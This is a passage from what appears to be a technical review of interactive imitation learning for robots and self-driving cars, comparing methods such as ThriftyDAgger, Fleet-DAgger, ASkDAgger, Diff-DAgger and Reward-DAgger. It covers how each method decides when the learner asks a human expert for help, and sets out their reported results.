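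De Vita and colleagues reached 71.0% with a different signal. Their network takes the first half of a vehicle's recorded path and predicts the second half, which the car has already observed. They calculate how strongly the prediction error would change the network's final layer, and treat a large value as a sign of an unfamiliar scene. The method needs no ensemble, but the signal was less dependable on another dataset, where unfamiliar manoeuvres often produced smaller values than familiar ones.

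However, a model may drive well in a new city and fail in a rare situation in a familiar one, so recognising a new city is different from recognising a mistake. Malinin and colleagues, who include two of RIP's inventors, made this point when they introduced the Shifts dataset. They proposed replacing the model's most uncertain predictions with correct answers, as if a human had supplied them, and measuring how much error remains. This measure is much closer to what a car needs when deciding whether to ask. De Vita and colleagues did not test whether RIP's variance tracked its errors, so their result counts against RIP as a detector of new places but does not show whether it would choose the right moments to ask.

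Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) provide encouraging evidence on that question in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*. They trained simulated cars by reinforcement learning and estimated epistemic uncertainty from five dropout passes. The most uncertain cars failed (collided, left the road or did not finish) 14.8 times as often as the least uncertain. The calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual failure rates, was only 0.014, but this is less impressive given that at most about 3.6% of the cars failed. The maps were new to the cars but came from the same dataset as the training maps, so the shift was much smaller than encountering a roundabout for the first time.

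Marvi and colleagues used uncertainty to create difficult training situations rather than to ask for help. During training, they rewarded half the cars for making their neighbours more uncertain, which gave the other cars harder situations to practise on. Without further training, the resulting policy also did better on two other datasets than a policy trained in the ordinary way, for example 82.4% compared with 78.0% on Argoverse 2. Where a good simulator exists, some of the situations that would trigger queries on the road can be used for training beforehand.

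Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tried to predict failures without measuring uncertainty. They trained a small monitor on the internal features of three already trained driving networks, using recorded collisions, route deviations and red-light or stop-sign violations as labels. For one network, the monitor had a ROC-AUC of 83.3% for predicting a failure in the next two seconds, compared with 71.5% for a simpler signal based on how much the car's recent plans and controls had changed.

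In practice the difference was smaller. With false alarms limited to 5% of frames, each signal gave a warning before only about half of the failures. At 20 frames per second, this limit allows an average of one falsely flagged frame per second, though these may come in bursts. The monitor also has to learn from recorded failures, whereas RIP needs only demonstrations. Liang and colleagues did not compare it with an ensemble, so it is unclear which would warn a driver better.

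Cost is another reason some newer systems avoid ensembles. *Mimir* (2025) acknowledges that an ensemble can detect distribution shift and help a planner recover, but argues that training several models makes deployment much more expensive.

### When to slow down and when to ask

When uncertainty is high, the car can also slow down, which needs no expert. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a planner that generates 128 possible plans for every frame. If the speeds in these plans vary too much, the car brakes. In towns absent from the training data, this braking rule raised the driving score from 76.4 to 78.1, but individual evaluations varied by 4 to 5 points. In denser traffic, the score fell slightly, from 62.6 to 61.9. The car hit other vehicles less often but ran out of time on more routes.

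Wintel and colleagues found that the car was interacting with other traffic in 83 of the 100 most uncertain moments of one evaluation. They attribute this uncertainty at least partly to the unpredictability of other drivers. All 128 plans come from a single model, and their variance cannot separate this aleatoric uncertainty from epistemic uncertainty.

The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. When it is unclear whether another driver will pull out, an expert may not know either, but braking gives the car time to observe what the driver does. At the cones, waiting reveals nothing new, so the car has to query the expert. RIP's comparison of separately trained models is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, so it is in principle the better trigger for a query.

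*SUPER-AD* (2025) takes a third approach. It estimates the uncertainty in the car's interpretation of each part of the camera image and feeds this estimate into the planner. The planner has no fixed response to uncertainty, so it can allow for a doubtful patch of road instead of ruling it out.

*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* covers both when to ask for advice and when to stop. While training in CARLA to cross junctions without traffic lights, the learner asks a scripted expert for advice when either kind of uncertainty is high compared with its recent values. Advice for a single time step made almost no difference, with 67.3% of test runs succeeding compared with 67.0% without advice. When the expert kept control for five steps and the learner then had to manage alone for at least five, success rose to 73.5%. Making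 advice available for 75% of training instead of 50% reduced success to 64.2%, because the learner came to depend on the expert.

These results suggest that the duration of help matters as well as its timing. An AdaRIP query returns a plan covering several steps, which may be more useful than a single action. After training, the learner in the junction study had no expert, and stopped whenever its aleatoric uncertainty was unusually high. That raised success to about 76%, a small gain given that results varied by around 5 points between runs.

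### Takeovers by real drivers

Some of this research still uses a scripted expert. In *TakeAD* (2025), a rule-based program takes over for two seconds when its steering differs from the learner's by more than a set amount, a test similar to SafeDAgger's definition of an unsafe state. The learner then trains on the recorded takeovers.

*Improving While Deployed* (2026) used takeovers by real drivers. Their cars recorded the 30 seconds before and after each takeover, and 11,162 recordings remained after engineers removed faulty data. Drivers took over mostly because of problems with navigation or lane changes. Since drivers often react late, the method moves the correction to an earlier point in the recording. A separate network then selects which of the resulting paths the driving model should learn from.

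Training on human takeovers shares AdaRIP's aim of turning help on the road into better driving later. But the person decides when to take over, so the car doesn't need to estimate its own uncertainty. Because training happens after the drive, engineers can discard bad corrections and check that the model can still drive on ordinary roads. AdaRIP would have to do both within seconds, while the car is moving.

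## ThriftyDAgger: asking about novelty and risk within a budget

The doubt rule misses moments that are familiar but leave little room for error, such as when a robot arm fits a ring over a peg. ThriftyDAgger, which Hoque and colleagues introduced in 2021, therefore adds an estimate of risk, the chance that the learner will fail at the task. It also replaces hand-picked thresholds with a query budget that sets how often the learner may ask.

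### Estimating the chance of failure

ThriftyDAgger trains five networks on different random resamples of the demonstrations and measures uncertainty, or novelty, as the variance among the actions they predict. An action has several components, such as a sideways movement and a rotation, so the method averages the variance over them.

Risk comes from a separate network Q(s, a), which estimates how likely the learner is to reach the goal if it takes action a in state s and then continues without help:

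Q(s, a) = expected value of γᵏ

risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

Here k is the number of steps until the task succeeds, and an attempt that never succeeds counts as zero. With γ = 0.9999, success after 100 steps still counts as 0.99, so the risk is close to the probability of failure. If the learner would finish the task from a given state in four out of ten attempts, its risk there is about 0.6.

Q learns by temporal-difference learning, as AIM's function does. Its target is 1 in a goal state and otherwise γ times the estimate for the next step. ThriftyDAgger computes that estimate for the action the learner would choose, whereas AIM uses the worst possible action. The data come from the expert's actions and from the learner's unaided test runs, ten after every 2,000 steps in the peg task. Hoque and colleagues argue that a rough estimate is enough because Q only has to separate risky states from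 the rest, not rank similar actions as reinforcement learning would require.

Because risk covers the whole remaining attempt, it can be high long before the difficult step. If the learner fails at the peg six times out of ten, the risk is already about 0.6 while the ring is in free space, and it rises further only in the attempts that go wrong. Hoque and colleagues' project page shows one attempt in which the ring's awkward starting position was enough to trigger a request, and another in which the arm missed its grasp and novelty triggered the request.

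Estimating risk also requires a program that detects success and enough failures to train Q, neither of which imitation learning normally needs. Failures do little harm in a simulator, but a real car would have to crash, or come close, to supply them. When the car first meets the cones, Q has no data about such places. Hoque and colleagues trust Q's estimate only near its training data and rely on novelty elsewhere. But if all five networks follow the old white line, novelty is low and the car may not ask for help. After a few failures there, Q could flag the place even though the networks still agreed.

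### Asking and handing back

The learner asks for help if novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. The expert then keeps control until their actions differ little from the learner's and the risk has fallen below a second, lower threshold.

The stricter test for handing back comes from LazyDAgger. Control engineers call the gap between two switching thresholds a hysteresis band. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 uses one to avoid constant switching. On three simulated walking and running robots, Hoque and colleagues found that LazyDAgger switched control 46% to 79% less often than SafeDAgger. LazyDAgger also added noise to the expert's actions during takeovers so that the learner saw a wider range of states, and learners trained without this noise did worse.

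In LazyDAgger's cloth-folding trials, however, the two thresholds were equal and no noise was added, so the improvement over SafeDAgger came from measuring the discrepancy during a takeover instead of predicting it.

ThriftyDAgger's extra condition on risk covers a case that discrepancy alone does not. If the ring is wedged against the peg, the expert and the learner may briefly choose the same movement, so the discrepancy is near zero. The expert keeps control because the risk is still high.

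### Thresholds from a budget

An engineer using LazyDAgger has to repeat the training for each pair of thresholds, which takes more of the expert's time. ThriftyDAgger needs only a budget α, the share of time steps in which the learner may ask. After each attempt, it sets the novelty and risk thresholds so that a share α of each signal's values, taken from all the states the learner has visited, lies above its threshold. With α = 0.01 and 5,000 stored states, the 50 highest values of each signal lie above its threshold. For handing control back to the learner, the risk threshold is the median of the past risk values, and the discrepancy threshold is the average discrepancy in the states the expert has visited.

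The learner can ask for help in up to 2α of states, twice the target rate, because novelty and risk can each trigger a request and may be high in different states. In the peg task, with a target of 1%, novelty triggered requests in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%. Hoque and colleagues consider each figure approximately within the budget, but the total can reach 1.94%. ThriftyDAgger remains a common baseline, including in *Reward-DAgger* (2026), and its budget varies from study to study. In MetaDrive, Cai and colleagues allowed 5% for novelty and 1% for risk, which permits requests in up to 6% of states.

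These shares are also measured on past states. If the learner enters an unfamiliar area, most states there may exceed a threshold that only 1% of earlier states exceeded.

The budget also limits how often takeovers start but not how long they last. Over 10,000 training steps in the peg task, ThriftyDAgger had 84 takeovers, and the expert controlled the arm for 4,153 steps, or 42% of the time. SafeDAgger had 334 takeovers but only 1,540 expert steps. An average takeover lasted about 49 steps under ThriftyDAgger and fewer than 5 under SafeDAgger. ThriftyDAgger's takeovers are probably longer because it hands back control only when the risk falls below the median of the learner's past values. An engineer can shorten them by setting the threshold above the median.

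### Peg insertion and block stacking

In the peg task, a person controlled a simulated arm with a keyboard, and the simulator paused until each command arrived. All interactive methods started from the same 30 demonstrations and ran for 10,000 steps. The table counts expert steps after those first demonstrations, which for cloning were additional demonstrations.

| Method | Takeovers in training | Expert steps | Success alone | Success with help |
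|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | – | 1,317 | 24/100 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24/100 | 17/20 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48/100 | 11/20 |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 57/100 | 20/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 60 | 2,555 | 49/100 | 12/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 87 | 936 | 49/100 | 18/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73/100 | 20/20 |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best learner, and removing either the novelty or the risk signal lowered performance by 24 percentage points. It even did better than HG-DAgger, in which a person who knew the task decided when to take over. Hoque and colleagues conclude that its requests for help were at least as informative as the person's decisions to intervene.

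The comparison does not fully support this, because ThriftyDAgger's learner trained on more than twice as many expert steps as HG-DAgger's and four times as many as LazyDAgger's. More data does not explain the whole difference, since the version without novelty had 2,555 expert steps and succeeded less often than HG-DAgger's learner. But measuring how much the timing of the requests contributed would require a comparison at equal numbers of expert steps. Each method also had only one training run of 10,000 steps, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

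The second simulated task, stacking one block on another, was harder because both blocks started in random positions. ThriftyDAgger's learner succeeded in 52 of 100 attempts, compared with 56 for HG-DAgger's, 40 for LazyDAgger's and 3 for SafeDAgger's. Both signals helped again, but here novelty mattered far more than risk. ThriftyDAgger's successes fell to 31 without the risk signal and to 8 without the novelty signal.

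### The burden on the expert

Whether 84 long takeovers are easier on a person than 334 short ones depends on the effort of switching. ThriftyDAgger's version of the burden formula from LazyDAgger counts whole takeovers instead of single switches:

B = C(L + I),

where C is the number of takeovers, I is the average number of expert actions in each, and L is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, measured in time steps. Ten takeovers of two actions each cost 10L + 20, while two takeovers of ten actions cost 2L + 20. The number of expert actions is the same, but with L = 10 the burdens are 120 and 40.

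Multiplying out the formula gives these burdens for the peg task:

| Attempts counted | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful ones in training, per attempt | 3.89L + 19.8 | 1.46L + 13.2 | 0.88L + 43.6 |
| All in training, total | 334L + 1,540 | 82L + 996 | 84L + 4,153 |
| Successful ones after training, per attempt | 4.00L + 19.5 | 1.73L + 12.6 | 1.35L + 21.3 |

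In the top row, ThriftyDAgger takes less of the expert's time than SafeDAgger only if L exceeds (43.6 − 19.8) / (3.89 − 0.88), or about 8 time steps. Participants in a later user study took about 2 seconds per action, and at that pace 8 steps take about 16 seconds. A person busy with other work might need that long to take over, but someone already watching the arm would not.

Hoque and colleagues counted only successful attempts because failed ones usually run to the limit of 175 steps, which inflates the number of actions. Leaving out the failures also omits takeovers that did not save the attempt. Over all attempts, the break-even point with SafeDAgger rises to about 10 steps. LazyDAgger had slightly fewer takeovers than ThriftyDAgger and a quarter of the expert steps, so by this count it required less of the expert for any L. ThriftyDAgger's advantage over LazyDAgger in this task is therefore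 that it produced a better learner, though training it took more of the expert's time.

After training, ThriftyDAgger's takeovers were much shorter, and it required less human effort than SafeDAgger when L exceeded about 0.7 of a step. The effort saved may therefore make up for the long takeovers during training if people keep supervising the learner for long enough.

### Three robots and a card game

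Ten people each supervised three simulated arms doing the peg task. When no arm needed help, the participants played Concentration, a card-matching memory game. A chime sounded whenever an arm requested help. With HG-DAgger, they watched the arms constantly instead of playing. Each participant tried all four methods in random order, for 350 time steps per method.

| Method | Takeovers | Expert actions | Tasks completed by the arms | Card pairs found |
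|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the arms completed 80% more tasks than with the next best methods, and participants found 58% more pairs than with LazyDAgger. ThriftyDAgger needed the fewest takeovers and the fewest expert actions, so it had the lowest burden here regardless of the switching delay. Participants found HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger more demanding and frustrating. They struggled to keep track of three arms under HG-DAgger, and they felt the arms kept asking for help in very similar situations under SafeDAgger.

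The study had few participants, but the difference in completed tasks was about twice the spread between participants. Even with ThriftyDAgger, participants spent 365 of 626 seconds controlling the arms, so three robots took up more than half of one person's time.

Hoque and colleagues also tested ThriftyDAgger on a real surgical robot that had to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs, using only camera images. After 25 demonstrations and 1,500 further steps, its learner succeeded alone in 12 of 15 attempts, compared with 10 for HG-DAgger and none for cloning. The difference between 12 and 10 could easily be due to chance. With help available, both methods succeeded in all 15 attempts. Training also took similar expert effort, with 27 takeovers and 347 expert steps for ThriftyDAgger and 31 takeovers and 301 expert steps for HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger's main advantage in this test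 was that the person did not have to decide when to step in.

### Fleet-DAgger: sharing experts among many robots

In the user study, arms that needed help joined a queue, and participants served them in order of arrival. This becomes difficult in a large fleet. When the trained peg-insertion arm could ask for help, the expert controlled it for 20% of the steps, so a hundred such arms would keep at least 20 people busy, even if switching between arms took no time. ThriftyDAgger's thresholds don't account for how many people are available.

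*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) allocates a fixed number of experts among robots. At every time step, it gives each robot a priority score, and a free expert goes to the unassisted robot with the highest score. An expert stays for a minimum time, and longer if the robot's priority remains high. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if an expert is free.

Versions of Fleet-DAgger differ in the score they use to rank robots. The version based on EnsembleDAgger uses doubt. ThriftyDAgger's two thresholds cannot rank robots, so its fleet version rescales novelty and risk and adds them. Hoque and colleagues' own version, C.U.R., gives priority first to robots that have broken down and need a person to reset them, then to robots with high doubt, and then to robots that are likely to break down. Its "risk" is the chance of a breakdown, such as a fall, rather than the chance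 of missing a goal, so it also suits tasks with no end point, such as walking. Early in training, C.U.R. makes broken-down robots wait, because demonstrations are more useful then than putting a poor learner back to work.

Fleet-DAgger measures success by the return on human effort:

return = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time),

where M is the number of experts and N the number of robots. Suppose ten experts help a hundred robots, which complete 800 tasks for 100 units of human time. The return is about 0.79. If they complete only 600 tasks but use 50 units, it is about 1.18. The measure can therefore favour a fleet that gets less done, and it counts a breakdown only through the lost reward and the time people spend on the reset.

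In simulation, 100 robots shared ten experts, which were policies trained by reinforcement learning, on three tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four legs and turning a cube in a robot hand. C.U.R. completed the most tasks during training and had the highest return, up to 8.8 times that of other methods. The trained learners were then tested without demonstrations or takeovers. In the cube task, the learner trained by giving help to random robots completed about 7,360 turns, compared with 6,030 for C.U.R. and 4,300 for the fleet version of ThriftyDAgger. Random allocation had used about as much expert time as C.U.R., so on this task careful selection got more work done during training but produced a worse learner. On two legs, C.U.R.'s learner did only slightly better than the random one, with 771 successes to 746.

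In another test, four real arms pushed blocks and two of the researchers acted as the experts. C.U.R. again came first, but by a small margin. Hoque and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is less useful when the experts are people, who may choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes and so make the networks disagree.

Fleet-DAgger assumes that experts understand each scene immediately and move between robots without delay. This makes L zero in ThriftyDAgger's notation, the case where long takeovers are hardest to justify. In the simulations, a minimum takeover of five steps gave a better return than a minimum of one step or of twenty or more. With real people, the best minimum would probably be longer.

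Some recent robot fleets learn without human takeovers. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 robots that learn from their own actions, while people only mark whether each attempt succeeded and reset the scene.

### ASkDAgger: showing the plan before acting

A takeover gives the expert the whole job, even if the learner was about to do the right thing. Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues (2025), in *ASkDAgger*, let the learner show its plan first. When the learner is uncertain, a screen marks where it intends to pick up an object and where it intends to put it. The person can respond in three ways:

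- approve the plan, which the robot then carries out;
- reject it and mark the correct positions;
- relabel it as the right answer to a different instruction, for example when the robot was told to fetch a red bolt but planned to take a yellow one.

Every response adds an example to the training data. In a takeover, the learner's own plan would be lost.

Luijkx and colleagues criticise ThriftyDAgger for asking at a fixed rate, however good or bad the learner is. In ASkDAgger, the user instead chooses a target such as sensitivity, the share of the learner's wrong plans that trigger a query. The learner also asks at random with probability p, so that the computer gets answers about plans that seemed certain. If the threshold alone catches a share σ of the wrong plans, the total share is

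σ + p(1 − σ).

For a target of 0.9 with p = 0.2, the threshold has to catch 87.5% of the wrong plans. Setting this threshold requires an estimate of how often unchecked plans were wrong. The computer fits a curve to past answers that relates uncertainty to the chance of error, then uses it to fill in the missing answers. In a test on handwritten digits, the measured sensitivity was 0.899 for a target of 0.9. Without the filled-in answers it was only 0.628, because most of the known answers came from uncertain cases. HG-DAgger's threshold has a similar weakness, since its log contains only moments when the person took over.

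Random checks can also reveal mistakes that the doubt and risk estimates would both miss. If all the networks agreed on a wrong plan, a person would still see it one time in five when p = 0.2. That rate may be acceptable for a robot that sorts bolts. A car that checked this often would constantly interrupt its driver, but if it checked much less often, it would probably drive past the cones without asking.

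On simulated tabletop tasks, ASkDAgger's learners did at least as well as those of SafeDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, with fewer corrections. They did better than the others with objects that the training instructions had never named, but some of these objects had appeared in the training scenes, and relabelled mistakes supplied examples of them. The comparison with ThriftyDAgger is also weak evidence about learned risk estimates, because Luijkx and colleagues used their own version of the method, which has no network trained on success and failure and calculates risk from the learner's highest score for any position in the image.

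Approving a plan is faster than correcting it, but the time saved can be a small part of the full cycle. In a test on a real arm that put bolts into a model engine, approving a plan took 3.7 seconds on average and marking a corrected one took 7.0. With the time the robot needed to process the image, move and reset, a full cycle lasted about 37 seconds with an approval and 40 with a correction. Relabelling added only about 8 seconds because the robot did not have to carry out the relabelled plan. These figures come from a 45-minute recording of a single experiment.

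The plan must also stay valid while the person reviews it. A bolt stays in its holder while the person decides whether the robot should grasp it, but a steering command is out of date within a fraction of a second. Luijkx and colleagues therefore recommend ASkDAgger for choosing among ready-made skills such as grasping and inserting, and suggest leaving fast control to methods that let a person step in directly.

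## Diff-DAgger and Reward-DAgger: when to ask with generative robot policies

Doubt, the variance among proposed actions, is a useful warning only if the expert has one main action in each situation. Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of the road, and the expert passes it on the left half the time (steering −0.40) and on the right half the time (steering 0.40). A network trained on squared error does best by steering 0, straight at the obstacle. This gives an average squared error of 0.16, while always steering 0.40 would give 0.32. Five such networks might return −0.01, 0.02, 0, 0.01 and −0.02. Their variance is 0.0002, the same as on the ordinary bend, so the car hits the obstacle without asking for help.

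A generative policy learns the full range of the expert's actions and samples one each time it acts. Five samples might be −0.41, 0.39, 0.40, −0.40 and 0.42, and any of them would get the car past the obstacle. But their variance is about 0.157, far above the threshold of 0.01, so the car asks for help even though its training covered that place well.

### Diffusion policies and vision-language-action models

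Most generative robot policies use diffusion or the closely related flow matching. To train a diffusion policy, the computer adds random noise to a recorded sequence of expert actions, and the network learns to separate the noise from the actions. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a plan remains. Depending on the starting noise, the plan may go left or right, but it rarely goes down the middle. In flow matching, the network instead outputs the direction to move the noisy sequence at each step. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025) uses diffusion to capture the variety of human driving.

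Vision-language-action models follow written instructions. They usually start from a network trained on images and text, and many add a flow-matching component that generates the actions.

These models are large, so an ensemble takes a lot of compute. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, used models with 550 million to 6 billion parameters and considered training several from scratch too computationally demanding. Instead, they trained two copies of one existing model a little further, each with the data in a different order. This takes much less compute, but the copies may share any mistake the original model had already learned.

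In *Coherent Moment Propagation*, Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid the second copy by estimating how much the last layer's weights could vary. For one model, this takes 75 megabytes of storage instead of 1.2 gigabytes. But each of the seven single-model estimates they timed took at least half a second per decision, long enough for a car at 50 miles per hour to travel 11 metres.

### The denoising loss as a signal

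Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, also use a single policy. Once the policy has proposed a plan, the computer adds fresh noise to it and measures how well the network can identify that noise, just as in training. In the simplest version,

noisy plan = √α · a + √(1 − α) · ε

loss = ‖ε − ε̂‖²

where a is the proposed plan, ε is the noise, ε̂ is the network's estimate of it, and α sets how much of the plan remains.

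For example, if a plan has a single steering action of 0.40, with α = 0.96 and ε = 0.5, the noisy value is 0.98 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.492. Experts in the training data steered about 0.40 or −0.40 at the obstacle. Only 0.40 is close to 0.492, so a well-trained network can estimate the noise as about 0.5. If it estimates 0.45, the loss is 0.0025. In an unfamiliar scene it might estimate −0.5, which gives a loss of 1. Diff-DAgger averages the loss over 512 random draws of the noise and its strength.

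This score tests one plan at a time, so a second valid plan does little to raise it. The second plan can still have some effect, because a plan to steer left and a plan to steer right look similar under heavy noise.

The threshold is usually the 99th percentile of the same loss across all training examples. The robot asks for help when the loss exceeds this threshold for one or two decisions in a row, depending on the task. The expert then finishes the task, and after several takeovers the policy trains on the enlarged dataset.

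Diff-DAgger's score comes from the same network as the plan, so it can still miss confident mistakes caused by the learner's visual features, as SafeDAgger's classifier can.

### Diff-DAgger's results

Lee and colleagues used three simulated tasks: stacking cubes, pushing a T-shaped block to a target and plugging in a charger. The experts were motion planners and policies trained by reinforcement learning. In one version of the pushing task, two experts took turns, one preferring to rotate the block clockwise and the other anticlockwise.

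To test failure prediction, they trained each policy until it succeeded about half the time, then ran it 100 times without help. Every method used diffusion policies, and EnsembleDAgger used five. The table shows how often each method would have asked for help in failed runs and, after the slash, in successful ones.

| Task | Diff-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 88% / 23% | 81% / 69% | 95% / 79% |
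| Pushing, one expert | 83% / 8% | 100% / 89% | 100% / 98% |
| Pushing, two experts | 100% / 48% | 29% / 10% | 58% / 34% |
| Plugging | 68% / 18% | 22% / 73% | 26% / 69% |

With two experts, EnsembleDAgger asked too rarely, the opposite of the false alarm at the obstacle. Lee and colleagues suggest that the experts' different plans increased the variance in the training data. The threshold comes from those data, so it rose too, and the method missed real failures. But with one expert it asked in almost every run, so multiple valid plans cannot be its only problem. The length of the plans may be another, since small differences between networks can grow over 32 or 64 actions.

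Diff-DAgger's false-alarm rate was also highest with two experts, perhaps partly because all methods used the 90th percentile as the threshold there instead of the 99th.

Lee and colleagues then trained policies from camera images, giving every method the same number of demonstrations for each task. These are the final success rates without help:

| Task | Cloning | EnsembleDAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
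|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 85% | 83% | 86% | 94% |
| Pushing, one expert | 72% | 81% | 81% | 87% |
| Pushing, two experts | 71% | 59% | 68% | 79% |
| Plugging | 49% | 37% | 47% | 84% |
| Stacking, real robot | 60% | – | – | 80% |
| Bread into toaster, real robot | 80% | – | – | 95% |

EnsembleDAgger did worse than cloning on three of the four simulated tasks, so poorly timed requests can produce less useful data than ordinary demonstrations. On the real robot, a person took over with a virtual-reality controller. Each figure from these tests comes from only 20 runs, so chance could explain the gains over cloning. Using one policy instead of five made each round of retraining 7.8 times faster in the pushing task.

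### Tests by other researchers

*DISEIL* (Khanal, A V and Rana, 2026) compared Diff-DAgger with SafeDAgger, DropoutDAgger, EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger in simulation, allowing each method 20 new demonstrations. Diff-DAgger's policy succeeded most often in six of eight robot settings, by 0.7 to 8.2 percentage points, and tied for first in another. No person acted as the expert in these settings.

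Their method uses Diff-DAgger's signal to find failures, then groups similar ones and selects which group the next demonstration should address. It beat Diff-DAgger in all eight settings, by 0.4 to 4.4 points, so it matters which failures are corrected as well as which signal is used to find them.

Diff-DAgger's score did less well on a vision-language-action model. *EqC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested it on simulated tasks with changes such as new camera angles and lighting, where it predicted failure with a ROC-AUC of 84.3%, compared with 92.4% for EqC's own method. EqC's method generates a plan by repeatedly adjusting the actions to increase a learned score, and treats an unusual pattern of increases as a warning. Diff-DAgger's score reached 88.9% when applied to EqC's policy, so more than half of the gap came from the policy and the rest from the signal. In 50 runs of a real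 block-stacking task, Diff-DAgger's scores for successes and failures overlapped through most of the run.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the human expert with an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that had practised folding garments with the robot. The agent took over when their warning signal stayed high. Training the policy on six of the agent's recoveries raised its success rate from 30% to 100% over 20 trials. *WISER-RL* (2026) also lets a GPT model take over, but its trigger is still disagreement among sampled actions, smoothed over time. It could therefore raise false alarms when several plans are valid.

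### Progress as a trigger

*Reward-DAgger*, from October 2026, monitors task progress instead of the policy's uncertainty. A separate model, Robometer-4B, uses the camera images and the written instruction to estimate progress on a scale from 0 to 1. It was pretrained on many robot tasks and stays fixed while the policy learns.

The computer measures the trend with a rank correlation between progress and time. The correlation is +1 if progress always rises, −1 if it always falls and about 0 if there is no trend. Either of two patterns brings in the expert:

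- **A drop:** over the last 75 steps, the correlation is below −0.9 and progress is at least 0.05 below its highest value in that window.
- **A stall:** over the last 225 steps, the correlation is below 0.

If a cup slips from the gripper, progress might fall steadily from 0.60 to 0.40, which triggers the first rule. A slow slide from 0.600 to 0.598 doesn't trigger it because the drop must be at least 0.05. The second rule catches a robot that keeps missing its grasp while progress stays around 0.30. When either rule triggers, the expert controls the robot for the rest of the attempt, and the policy trains on the correction.

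### LIBERO and the real robot

The simulated tests used four long household tasks from LIBERO, a robot manipulation benchmark. The learner was a diffusion policy, and the expert was a frozen copy of π0.5, a vision-language-action model. The first comparison measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs that triggered a request and the share of successful runs that did not. Reward-DAgger's best balanced accuracy was at least 96% on every task, higher than that of Diff-DAgger, ThriftyDAgger and three other failure detectors, including logpZO, which looks for unfamiliar observations, and a version of *SAFE*.

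The progress model needed no further training for these tasks, but its two rules have five settings. The researchers chose among 3,600 combinations using runs with known outcomes, whereas each rival method had one setting to adjust. They scored the choices on separate runs, which limits the advantage of having more settings to tune. Settings chosen on three tasks together worked as well on a fourth, though alarms came about 7% later. Settings chosen on a single task were less reliable.

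More accurate alarms also came later. At a balanced accuracy of 95%, the alarm in failed runs came on average after 30% to 45% of the maximum time allowed, compared with about 20% at a balanced accuracy of 80%. After three rounds of training with the π0.5 expert, Reward-DAgger produced the best learner on two of the four tasks and was competitive on the others.

On a real robot arm, π0.5 was the learner and a human teleoperator was the expert. The settings were the same as in simulation. The table shows success rates without expert help after two rounds, with 20 runs per figure.

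| Task | Before training | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger | Reward-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 65% | 55% | 70% | 80% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 25% | 40% | 40% |
| Move bread from toaster to bowl | 35% | 50% | 30% | 45% |
| Take two objects out of a basket | 75% | 80% | 80% | 90% |

Across all four tasks, Reward-DAgger's learner succeeded in 51 of 80 runs, compared with 44 for Diff-DAgger's and 42 for ThriftyDAgger's. These differences could be due to chance. Diff-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger often asked for help during runs that were going well, especially in the early rounds.

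The researchers also calculated a return on human effort, as Fleet-DAgger does, but defined it as the success rate with help divided by one plus the share of runs with a takeover. For example, 90% success with takeovers in half the runs gives 0.60. Reward-DAgger had the highest return in 9 of 12 comparisons. But in these runs a person only judged whether an expert could still have rescued the task when the alarm went off, so the figures don't account for rescues that might have failed.

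### Warnings before and after an error

An unfamiliarity signal can rise before the robot does anything wrong, whereas progress stalls or falls only afterwards. *Reward-DAgger* acknowledges this and warns that its method is poorly suited to high-risk settings. A robot can usually retry a missed grasp, but a car that leaves its lane may not be able to recover. If a car's computer made 20 decisions a second, the shorter window alone would last almost 4 seconds, during which a car at 50 miles per hour would travel about 84 metres. An engineer could shorten the window, but it would then react more to random fluctuations in the estimate.

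Progress is also harder to define on a road. A car drifting towards a parked lorry keeps getting closer to its destination until it hits the lorry, while a car correctly waiting at a red light makes no progress.

Unfamiliar observations do not always lead to failure, so the method in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) monitors the consistency of the robot's actions and its progress. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only when two separate signals give a warning, and it needs no examples of failure. Requiring both signals reduces false alarms but misses any failure that only one of them detects.

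Römer and colleagues reduced false alarms by changing how they compare the two copies of their model. They give both copies the same half-finished plan and measure how differently each would adjust it. If both have learned to pass the obstacle on either side, they should adjust a plan on the left in much the same way, so two valid routes cause little disagreement. In simulation and on a real robot, this method raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% and 54% for two detectors of unfamiliar observations. Its balanced accuracy was 72%, against 64% for the best alternative. In the real-robot tests it added 89 milliseconds to each decision, compared with half a second or more for the single-model methods.

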